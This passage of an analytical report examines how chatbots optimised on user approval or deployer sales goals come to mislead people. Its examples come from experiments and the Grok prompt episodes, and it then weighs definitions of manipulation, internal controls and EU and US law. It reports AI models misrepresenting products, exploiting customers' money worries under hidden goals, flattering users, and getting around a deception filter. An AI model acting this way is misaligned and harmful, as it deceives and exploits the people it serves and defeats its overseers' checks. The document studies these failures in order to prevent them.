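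The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, so one rare harmful reply that delighted a user could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. This method mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write, and they found that it preserved some of the model's original caution. All 11 of their models are small and old, so the correlations can't be extended to today's much larger models.

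### Competing for customers, voters and readers

The chatbots in these experiments had no competitors, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win an audience from a rival. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay true to the source. For each source, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people, who each read two messages and chose one.

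El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trained the model to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each person thought of the two messages. They ran every experiment with two descriptions of the audience. One was based on short biographies, mostly of fictional characters, and the other on age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city.

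With text feedback, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.8% of contests with their original versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of undesirable content. The table shows how much more common each kind became after training, relative to the original model:

| Content | Qwen, biographies | Llama, biographies | Qwen, demographics | Llama, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
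| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +39.6% | +14.0% | +6.0% | +46.7% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | +11.9% | +8.5% | +21.7% | +16.8% |
| Figures absent from the source, in campaign statements | +26.8% | +26.2% | +7.9% | +2.0% |
| Figures absent from the source, in social media posts | +188.6% | −28.9% | +77.4% | −3.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | +16.3% | +39.8% | −4.0% | +2.3% |

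Populist language increased in every column, and by more than the judge's variation between repeated runs. Misrepresentation also increased in every column, though less reliably. The other results depend on the model and the audience, and can also depend on the method. Qwen's posts contained far more unsupported figures after training, while Llama's contained fewer. For the demographic audience, the simpler method reduced the unsupported figures in Qwen's posts by 11.9%, while text feedback raised them by 77.4%. Five of the 20 changes are smaller than the judge's variation between runs.

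A large percentage increase can also be a small absolute change. With the simpler method and the biographical audience, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, the largest increase for sales, but this was a rise from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to 14. Training also barely helped Qwen to sell in that case. It won only 50.1% of contests, so the extra misrepresentation can hardly have been a trade-off for better sales. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Under the method that produced the sales gain, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, which is within the judge's noise.

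El and Zou checked one result with real people. Across 925 choices, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated figure of 55.9%. This supports the claim that training on a simulated audience can produce text that real people prefer. The participants weren't asked whether the descriptions had misled them, and they had no way to check the descriptions against a product.

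### When the deployer sets the goal

A deployer can also get misleading answers without any training, by adding a sentence to the system prompt. A sales manager could write that sentence, or an automatic search could find it by scoring prompts on sales. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 models respond to such a sentence. In each of 540 scenarios, a customer had two options. The researchers first asked the model 20 times which one it recommended, then told it to get the customer to take the other.

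In one scenario, an airline passenger who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Across the nine models with downloadable weights, the share of replies that pushed the chosen option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. It reached 69.3% when the prompt offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. To find out whether the models exploited weakness in particular, Jiang and colleagues paired each vulnerable customer with one who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then calculated:

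targeting = rise in exploitation for the vulnerable customer − rise for the matched customer

Exploitation here means using what the customer says about their situation as a reason to choose the promoted option. Targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. The models exploited customers who said they didn't understand the subject slightly less than those who said they did. When the prompt also told the models to hide the goal and sound neutral, they pushed it in only 26.2% of replies, but targeting of money worries hardly changed.

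Newer models differ sharply by developer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini followed the goal in 66.9% of replies and targeted both weaknesses. GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 31.3% and was less likely to exploit money worries than the matched statement. It advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol followed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the wording. Google's Gemini models followed it in 86.5% to 91.4%, and the newest tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money worries. How well a utility's customers are protected would therefore depend heavily on which supplier it rents a model from.

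Jiang and colleagues always chose the option the model had advised against, so the figures don't apply to a deployer whose commercial interest matches the customer's. The conversations were also invented, and each had only one reply. Two language models labelled the replies, though they agreed with the human annotators in 96% of the cases where those annotators agreed with each other.

### Whether people notice

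Customers could punish a misleading chatbot if they recognised what it was doing. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later renamed *Ads that Talk Back*, tested this with 179 Americans. The researchers asked each person to spend about 11 minutes using a chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group got ordinary answers. A second got answers containing product recommendations chosen to fit the topic and a profile of the user. A third got the same kind of advertisements with a "Sponsored" link below the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half the older GPT-3.5.

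Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many didn't realise these were advertisements. Some thought the chatbot had mentioned a company because it was popular, and some mistook the links for references. About half of the 58 people who had the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and no more than four clicked it. More people asked the chatbot itself, but its answers were unreliable. One participant reported that it had denied being paid to advertise.

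People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than people who used it without advertisements. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled. Participants who learned about the advertising called it manipulative, and some said they felt tricked. These results show the pattern from the utility's example in real people. A deployer that compared the three versions on ratings alone would choose the unlabelled advertisements. However, the differences in ratings are uncertain because only about 30 people used each version. The chatbot also advertised at every relevant opportunity, so people might find rarer advertisements less intrusive but even harder to spot.

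People can miss manipulation even when they see a manipulative answer beside a neutral one. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people such pairs in 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted commercial agendas and intrusive questions, but often missed flattery and excessive politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. A few preferred the manipulative answer because it was comforting or convenient. Ordinary users see only one answer, which makes manipulation harder to spot.

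An AI adviser's hidden goals can also change what people choose. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026), which Jiang and colleagues summarise, people took advice from GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful, so the harm would not have shown up in a satisfaction score.

Outside auditors do better than users, but only in some cases. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers that could tell with 83% accuracy whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation, compared with 50% for guessing. But if the deployer had told the assistant to hide its goal, classifiers trained only on open sales goals could barely tell whether the push came from the deployer or from the model itself. Two human annotators scored 56% and 66% on a small sample. Training the classifiers on examples of hidden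 goals helped considerably, so an auditor who knows what to look for can find traces of these goals.

### From simulated audiences to live services

The most alarming results, the targeting of a 2% minority and the misrepresentation under competition, rest on simulated audiences, which may not react as real people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Simulated users also kept seeking a close relationship however the model responded, so simulated conversations may become less realistic as they get longer. Because simulated users are so easy to please, they could reward flattery that would irritate real customers.

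Real customers can also check a claim against what they know and punish a chatbot for inventing things, as El and Zou acknowledge. But the problem Williams and colleagues describe could arise even if only a small minority of real users behaved like the susceptible ones in their experiment, which is plausible for people who badly want approval. They did not run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback taught models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers were right.

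Live services have so far shown milder effects. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because users reacted to goodbyes with hearts, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had done well with users but flattered them. The chatbots that became less accurate as they became more persuasive about politics were talking to real people, but in paid surveys. None of these cases shows a commercial chatbot learning from its customers' reactions to single out vulnerable people, but they do show that the first steps, rewarding what pleases people and failing to notice the side effects, happen outside the laboratory.

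The AI judges in these studies are a different source of uncertainty, because they count only what their instructions describe. El and Zou's test for disinformation looks for numbers that aren't in the source, so it would flag a correct figure taken from elsewhere and miss a false claim that contains no number.

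## When responding to feedback becomes narrative management

Even if its chatbot says nothing false, the utility could still use customers' reactions to decide which true reasons they hear. *Narrative management* means choosing an AI's account of a matter based on how audiences react to it, at the expense of accuracy and completeness. It can be hard to recognise because good communicators also change their words when people react badly. If customers complain about a confusing sentence on debt, one utility might rewrite it and another might delete it, and both could say they had responded to feedback.

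### Crafted talk

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in how politicians use polls. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Jacobs and Shapiro write that politicians can consult polls to decide on a policy, or choose the policy first and then use polls to find the words, symbols and arguments most likely to win people over. They call the second use "crafted talk". Consultants to both American parties admitted that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

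Politicians who use crafted talk rarely defend a policy on its merits. They repeat one consideration, hoping people will judge the policy by it, a technique known as priming. Republicans in the 1990s, for example, talked about "big government" to remind people of their unease about government. The utility's managers have already decided on the price rise, and Version B would prime customers to think about pipes when they judge the bill.

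Jacobs and Shapiro base their argument mainly on Bill Clinton's 1993–94 attempt to reform health care and on the Republican Congress that followed. They accept that polls still shaped some policies, such as the 1996 minimum wage increase. Their evidence also suggests that crafted talk often fails. Support for Clinton's health plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, as his opponents attacked it and the press magnified the conflict. A customer who asks the utility's chatbot about a bill hears no opponent, so the utility would probably meet less resistance than a president does.

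### The case for adapting to an audience

Jacobs and Shapiro think policymakers should generally follow the public's preferences, and that elites use the word "pandering" to belittle a government that does so. In the Claremont Review of Books' summary, their position is that politicians don't pander but should. Jacobs and Shapiro accept that leaders may sometimes have to defy ill-informed opinion, but think they then owe the public a justification. By this standard, a utility that ignored its customers' complaints would be failing them.

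Adapting the presentation is ordinary too. *Neil Malhotra*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research on how American senators adjust their message to the constituents they are addressing. Some services exist to influence people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that software that picks a pupil's next mathematics exercise is useless unless it changes what the pupil believes. A definition that treated all deliberate influence as manipulation would count this software as manipulative.

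A deeper objection is that people may not already have opinions for an organisation to follow. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) starts from research showing that people's preferences depend on context. If so, representatives help form the opinions they are supposed to reflect, and no one can judge them simply by whether they match what the public already wanted. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch describes a tension between wanting control over representatives and wanting creativity from them.

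This is a fair description of the utility's customers. Few of them will have a view on how a water company should finance its pipes until someone explains the choice, and any explanation will influence the view they form. So the utility does nothing wrong merely by shaping opinion. But Disch's own standard is reflexivity, which roughly means that the process draws out objections from the people represented. Version B would still do poorly by that standard, because customers who never hear about the debt can't object to it.

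### What makes influence manipulative

In an influential account of digital technology, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk explains in *(Online) Manipulation* that they mean influence people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. Being hidden distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. Recent work on AI still uses a similar definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective they can't see.

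Version B seems to fit. Even customers who read the whole answer can't tell that the utility dropped a reason because other customers disliked it.

Klenk argues that manipulation can also be obvious. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though his tactic is plain. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed. That would make victims partly responsible for preventing it, and could tempt governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators. The utility could exploit this loophole by posting a notice that it uses customer ratings to choose answers. The influence would be less hidden, but customers still wouldn't know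 about the debt.

On Klenk's alternative account, a person acts manipulatively if they want to make someone do, think or feel something and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, then renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because manipulators often plan with great care. An A/B test scored only on approval is indifferent in this sense, since it would select version B whether or not the answer helped anyone understand the bill. This can be true even if nobody at the utility wanted to mislead people. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk argues that influence, including influence by automated systems, can be non-accidental without being intended.

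This definition is very broad. If the utility picked version A on approval alone, it would be just as indifferent, even though version A gives both reasons. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children. The definition is therefore good for identifying a risky way of choosing messages, but the utility would still have to examine the message it chose.

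Carroll and Chan's paper breaks manipulation into four properties and finds a difficulty with each:

| Property | What it would mean for version B | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Leaving out the debt raises the score | A system may never discover the behaviour that would pay |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how to keep customers content | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
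| Covertness | Customers don't know how the utility chose the answer | People can be unaware of the rule, the training or the whole system, and it is unclear which matters |
| Harm | Customers would have been better off without the influence | The result depends on what would have happened otherwise |

The utility example shows the last difficulty, since the utility could call version B helpful or harmful depending on the comparison it chose. Customers who read version B know more than they would with no explanation, because they have learned about the repairs, but less than they would if they had read version A.

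A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, but nobody knows how to measure intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, Susser and colleagues require the manipulator to act intentionally. An automatic search over system prompts, however, has no intentions in the usual sense. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence. The booking chatbot that began talking people out of their trips once a filter stopped it from lying may meet this test.

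Messaging can still be narrative management when everything in it is true. Someone who wants to stop a friend from boarding a plane can talk about recent crashes that really happened.

### Four questions the utility can answer

The utility doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree. It controls how it scores answers, what every answer must contain, what it publishes and how it runs the company, and it can ask a question about each:

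1. Does it measure success by what customers understand, or by whether they approve?
2. Can a true but unpopular statement survive a bad score?
3. Would it publish the versions it rejected?
4. Does feedback ever change its conduct as well as its words?

If deployers measure understanding, a message scores well only if it helps people see the reasons, which corrects the indifference Klenk describes. Approval is still worth measuring if the people who give it know the facts. Jacobs and Shapiro similarly define manipulation as moving people to opinions they wouldn't hold with the best available information. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people, after they have changed, whether they approve of the change. The utility could likewise wait a week, tell a random sample of version B's readers about the debt, and ask whether they think the original answer was fair.

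Whether an unpopular statement survives depends on how the utility combines its goals. In the earlier example, 70% of customers approved of version B and 60% approved of version A. Suppose the utility adds a bonus of λ points for any answer that mentions the debt. Version A then scores 60 + λ and wins only if λ is more than 10. If the debt becomes more unpopular and mentioning it costs 15 points, a bonus of 12 is no longer enough. A fixed requirement avoids this:

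choose the answer with the highest approval, among those that contain every required reason

The utility can then test as many wordings as it likes. If the sentence about debt scores poorly, staff can explain the debt better, but they can't leave it out. They have to write the list of required reasons before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to shorten it.

The question about publication is meant to reveal covert changes. For version B, an honest record would read "Customers liked the answer less when it mentioned our debt, so we took the debt out". A manager who would be embarrassed to publish that sentence has a good reason to reconsider the change. A company may have innocent reasons for not publishing everything, such as thousands of dull variants or instructions that protect against abuse, so the manager's willingness to publish matters more than publication itself. Openness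 also doesn't make an answer accurate, because a company can publish a slanted instruction and be proud of it.

The question about conduct comes from Jacobs and Shapiro's two uses of polls. If customers write that they can't afford the new bill, the utility could let them spread the payments. If they object to the debt, it could borrow less in future. Sometimes it will have good reasons not to change anything, since it has to repair pipes and repay lenders, so one refusal proves little. But if the utility rewrote the chatbot's script in response to complaints every month for five years and never changed a policy, it would be practising crafted talk.

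### Five changes to the utility's chatbot

Suppose 9 percentage points of the 12% price rise go towards debt and 3 towards repairs. The chatbot's current answer gives both reasons, and customers don't like it. The utility considers five changes:

| Change | Example | Effect on understanding | Does the debt survive? | Would the utility publish both versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | "We borrowed money, and most of the increase pays it back" | Should improve | Yes | Easily |
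| Warmer tone | "I'm sorry, I know this is a big increase", followed by the same reasons | Probably none | Yes | Easily |
| Reordered reasons | Repairs first, debt in the last sentence | May get worse | Yes, but fewer people notice it | Perhaps, with some discomfort |
| Omission | Repairs only | Gets worse | No | Unlikely |
| False claim | "The whole increase goes into new pipes" | Gets much worse | No | No |

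Clearer wording is the best use of feedback. It could lower the chatbot's ratings, because customers who didn't understand "the cost of debt" may be angrier once they do. A utility that measures understanding would keep the new wording anyway.

A warmer tone is harmless as long as the utility doesn't mistake higher approval for better understanding. If the apology raises approval from 60% to 66%, but still only half of customers can explain the rate increase, it has made the conversation more pleasant, which is worthwhile, but no more informative.

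Reordering the reasons is the borderline case. An answer that mentions the debt last would still include every required reason, but many readers will think the repairs are the main cause, when they account for a quarter of the increase. If the figures were reversed, the same order would be fine. The utility could fix this by giving the largest reason first or by stating both figures.

Omission is harder to judge because every short answer leaves things out. The utility needn't mention what it spends on envelopes, but it should mention the debt, because only the debt would change how anyone explains the price rise. The reason for the omission also matters. If nobody thought to include the debt, the answer is incomplete and staff should correct it. But if staff removed the mention of it because customers disliked reading about it, they have managed the narrative. The two answers might be identical,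 so an outsider would need the utility's records to tell them apart.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot also lets customers ask, "Is that the only reason?" Version B's chatbot must then either mention the debt or make a false claim. If the utility removed the page about debt from the chatbot's documents, the model might well answer yes, turning an omission that was safe in print into a false statement. The utility should ask its chatbot this question before releasing any shortened answer.

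The question about conduct concerns the company as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish between these five changes. A utility could do well on it by offering payment plans and still mislead people about the debt, while a utility that never changes a policy could explain its prices honestly. Tailoring also matters, because a change that is acceptable when everyone gets it may not be if only one group does.

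### Grok's political answers

The best-documented case of a company changing what its chatbot says about contested topics is Grok, which Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates in 2025. This method isolates the effect of the prompts fairly well.

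Under its 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. A business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

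The instructions therefore changed the answers. Three things might have led xAI to change the instructions.

#### Public complaints

In June 2025, a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had called right-wing violence deadlier. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. PolitiFact reports that xAI then told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The change did follow a user complaint, and Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* mentions other prominent right-wing critics.

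The effect of complaints seems to have depended on whether Musk agreed with them, so complaints can't be the whole explanation. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the instruction to be politically incorrect, but on 15 July it brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers again.

#### The owner's wishes

The evidence for Musk's influence is stronger. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk disliked this and said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then became low fertility rates, one of his main concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The answers that moved left show that his control was far from complete.

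Grok 4, released in July 2025, also searched for Musk's opinions. When the news agency AFP asked whether people should colonise Mars, the model first looked up his latest posts on the subject, according to SpaceDaily. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI but had been made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. If this explanation is right, an owner's views can shape a chatbot's answers without anyone instructing it to follow them. A utility's chatbot might repeat the company's press releases for the same reason.

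#### Measured reactions

None of these reports attributes the changes to chat logs, pooled ratings or A/B tests. xAI may have run such tests without disclosing them, but when Musk publicly promised a fix, he had decided that the answer was wrong before anyone could have tested a replacement. One user's complaint also doesn't measure how users react overall, because nobody knows how many others liked the original answer. Grok in 2025 is therefore good evidence that a company can quickly change a chatbot's account of political questions, but poor evidence that optimisation on users' reactions caused the changes.

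#### Grok in 2026

A newer study shows how hard it is to infer the cause of a model's political slant from the slant itself. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and demanded a choice, and said that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Parikh replied that simple prompts got the consumer apps to answer too, with largely similar results.

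Search results seem to matter a great deal. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The researchers also found extra instructions hidden from users in some of Grok's requests. Musk's wishes could explain Grok's preference, but OpenAI's model had an even stronger one, although OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias. A lopsided result doesn't show that anyone chose it, since it can come from the model's sources or training.

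#### What publishing the prompts achieved

xAI has been more open about its instructions than most companies. On 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI responded by publishing its system prompts, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Outsiders could then connect later changes in Grok's answers to particular sentences.

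The record had gaps, however. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July on a prompt, but Willison noticed that a sentence in that prompt was missing from the history xAI had published. Publishing the prompts also didn't stop xAI from telling Grok to be politically incorrect. And a record of prompts can't show why the company preferred one to another, which someone would need to know to identify narrative management.

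### Chat logs and a company's account of itself

None of the cases so far documents an organisation using chat logs to tune what its AI says about the organisation. The nearest example is a change to Grok that protected its owner. According to PolitiFact, users discovered in February 2025 that someone had altered Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. No one has reported that users' reactions played a part.

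Campaign texting is the closest example in its use of logs, since campaigns use what voters tell their AI agents to shape later messages. But NPR didn't identify a campaign that had changed how its agent described the candidate because voters reacted badly to the earlier description. The Government Digital Service also reads its chatbot's logs, but it judges changes partly on accuracy and completeness.

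The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the practice is rare. Deployers can already do each step, and few publish their prompts, let alone the versions they rejected. Researchers had a similar problem with presidents' private polling. According to MinnPost (2015), Druckman and Jacobs could study it only up to Ronald Reagan, who left office in 1989, because they had no access to later presidents' documents. To show that a utility had done this, an investigator would need the two answers, customers' scores for each, and a message in which someone decided to leave out the debt because of those scores.

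## Safeguards, laws and proposals

The utility could keep both answers, their scores and the reason for its choice, which would give an investigator most of what they need. It could also stop version B before release at any step in the loop, from collecting the logs to approving the winner. Most legal limits concern how a company handles data or whether people know they are talking to a machine, and few concern what the chatbot leaves out.

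### Controls inside the organisation

The evidence for internal controls is mostly indirect. It comes from organisations that lacked a control and had problems, or from experiments with simulated customers.

The utility can start by limiting who uses the logs and for what. Engineers who repair the chatbot need to read some conversations, but the staff who write its answers can work from totals. Anthropic's Clio suggests that this is practical, although its privacy protections aren't perfect. Totals rarely show why people disliked an answer, though. Deleting old conversations is probably a smaller loss. Meta's reward models went out of date within months, so two-year-old logs may be of little use for tuning. These limits protect customers' privacy, but they won't stop the utility from leaving the debt out of the answer, because it can choose version B by comparing two thumbs-up totals.

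Asking a sample of customers afterwards why their bill went up works against version B directly. It takes surprisingly few people, because leaving out a reason changes what customers know far more than it changes how they rate the answer. Suppose 60% of version A's readers mention the debt, compared with 30% of version B's readers, who heard about it elsewhere. The formula for A/B tests gives

16 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.3² = 44

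The utility therefore needs 44 replies per version, whereas it would need 37,000 customers per version to detect the difference in thumbs-up. At $2.50 per reply, the price Hewitt and colleagues assumed for campaign surveys, the test would cost $220. Subtler changes cost more to detect. If moving the debt to the last sentence cut the share who mention it from 60% to 55%, the utility would need about 1,600 replies per version, which would cost roughly $8,000 in total.

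Liang and colleagues' simulated shop supports this kind of measure, since deceiving customers no longer brought an advantage once their ratings reflected the facts. But the utility would have to accept less popular messages, as Baidu had to accept fewer predicted conversions when it rewarded its advertising model for accuracy.

A survey can reveal a missing fact only after customers have read the answer. A fixed list of required facts can prevent the omission, but because the chatbot writes each answer anew, someone has to check that the debt is mentioned. If staff read 300 randomly chosen answers about the price rise and all of them mention the debt, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers omit it. (If 1% did, the chance of finding no omissions in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) At a minute per answer, the check would take five hours. The list also has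 to be short, or every answer will be long and hard to read.

A model trained on approval may still get around the list, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot got around their filter. The model could, for example, mention the debt only in passing. The list therefore works best when used with the survey.

Someone also needs the power to reject a version that has won its test. The GPT-4o episode led OpenAI to adopt such a rule, but that is only one case, and testers' instincts will sometimes be wrong. A reviewer at the utility would be more credible if their bonus didn't depend on customer satisfaction. With a bandit algorithm, the review has to come before the test, because there may be no separate release to approve. Frequent retraining is harder to supervise, because at a company that updates its model as often as Cursor does, a person could approve the scoring rules and read samples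 but not examine every version.

Finally, the utility can store each variant with its system prompt, the documents behind it, the groups that received it, its scores, and a note of who made the decision and why. Such a record can be useful years later, as when outsiders used the Upworthy archive to find patterns and faults that the site's own editors had missed. Storage costs almost nothing. The main drawback is legal risk, since an opponent in court could demand the record, and staff who know this may stop writing down their reasons. If the utility required a written reason before every release, a blank entry would at least be easy to notice.

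### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The main ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
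3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system distorts behaviour and causes significant harm, but it does not require deception.

It is unclear how the main ban applies when nobody planned the manipulation. The words "or the effect" suggest that a company need not have intended the result, but a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that learned flattery from customer ratings does not use a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The harm condition is probably a bigger obstacle. The companion ban fits Jiang and colleagues' airline scenario well, because the model exploited the passenger's shortage of money. But a court would have to decide whether losing $270 by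 taking the voucher instead of the refund is significant harm for that passenger.

The EU's amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains that they extend Article 5 to systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. This extension does not affect customer messaging.

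The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). People must be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images and audio in a way that software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to do so, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Breaking the transparency rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

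#### Reusing conversations

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what an organisation in the EU can do with conversations that identify people. The organisation needs a legal ground for each use, must tell people about it, and can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Stricter rules protect sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.

The utility could argue that improving its answers is compatible with the original purpose of answering customers and serves a legitimate interest. That argument would be much weaker if it used customers' messages about money trouble to work out who would accept a repairs-only explanation. Customers can object to uses that rest on legitimate interests. But the GDPR does not cover totals that nobody can trace back to a person, and the utility needs only those totals to choose version B.

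The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package. As of 1 July 2026, that package still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

#### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on political advertising, 2024/900, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025), it covers advertisements distributed in the EU in any medium, even if the sponsor is based elsewhere. Each advertisement needs a label and a transparency notice with information such as the sponsor's contact details, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

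The definition of political advertising covers messages from political actors, and messages from anyone that are designed to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. It therefore seems to cover a campaign's chatbot. But the rules are awkward to apply to a chatbot, because it writes a new message for every voter, so there is no finished advertisement to which the campaign can attach a notice.

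The limits on targeting matter more for the feedback loop. An online political advertiser may use people's personal data to target them only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not profile people using sensitive data such as their political opinions. A campaign would probably break this rule if it built such profiles from voters' conversations with its AI agent and used them to choose each voter's next online advertisement. The limits cover online advertising, so they may not apply to plain text messages.

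### American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC need not prove intent, so a shop would struggle to defend a false product claim by explaining that its chatbot learned the claim from customers' clicks. California has its own laws against unfair business practices and misleading advertising. These laws generally protect consumers, not voters.

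American limits on reusing chats come largely from the states. Companies in California face private lawsuits under wiretapping law over the chat tools on their websites. A reform signed in 2026 restricts another kind of tracking lawsuit but does not affect the wiretapping claims, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Another new law lets consumers ask a business to delete information it gathered about them from other sources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped businesses from selling sensitive personal information to third parties.

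#### Telling people that they are talking to a bot

North Dakota and California have narrower disclosure laws than NPR describes. NPR reports that campaigns in both states must tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant.

North Dakota requires a disclaimer on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human" (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *House Bill No. 1167*, 2025). The law exempts content that uses AI only to generate text, so an ordinary texting agent seems to be exempt. A companion law, which may matter more, extended the state's offence of publishing "untrue, deceptive or misleading" political advertisements to text messages (KVRR, *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*). Both laws took effect on 1 August 2025 (State and Federal Communications, *North Dakota Legislature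 Adjourns Sine Die*, 2025).

The offence requires that the publisher knew the message was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A campaign that trained its agent to persuade might not know which of the agent's claims were false. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that nearly a third of the claims from their most persuasive chatbot were inaccurate, so a prosecutor could argue that deploying such an agent without checking what it tells voters is reckless.

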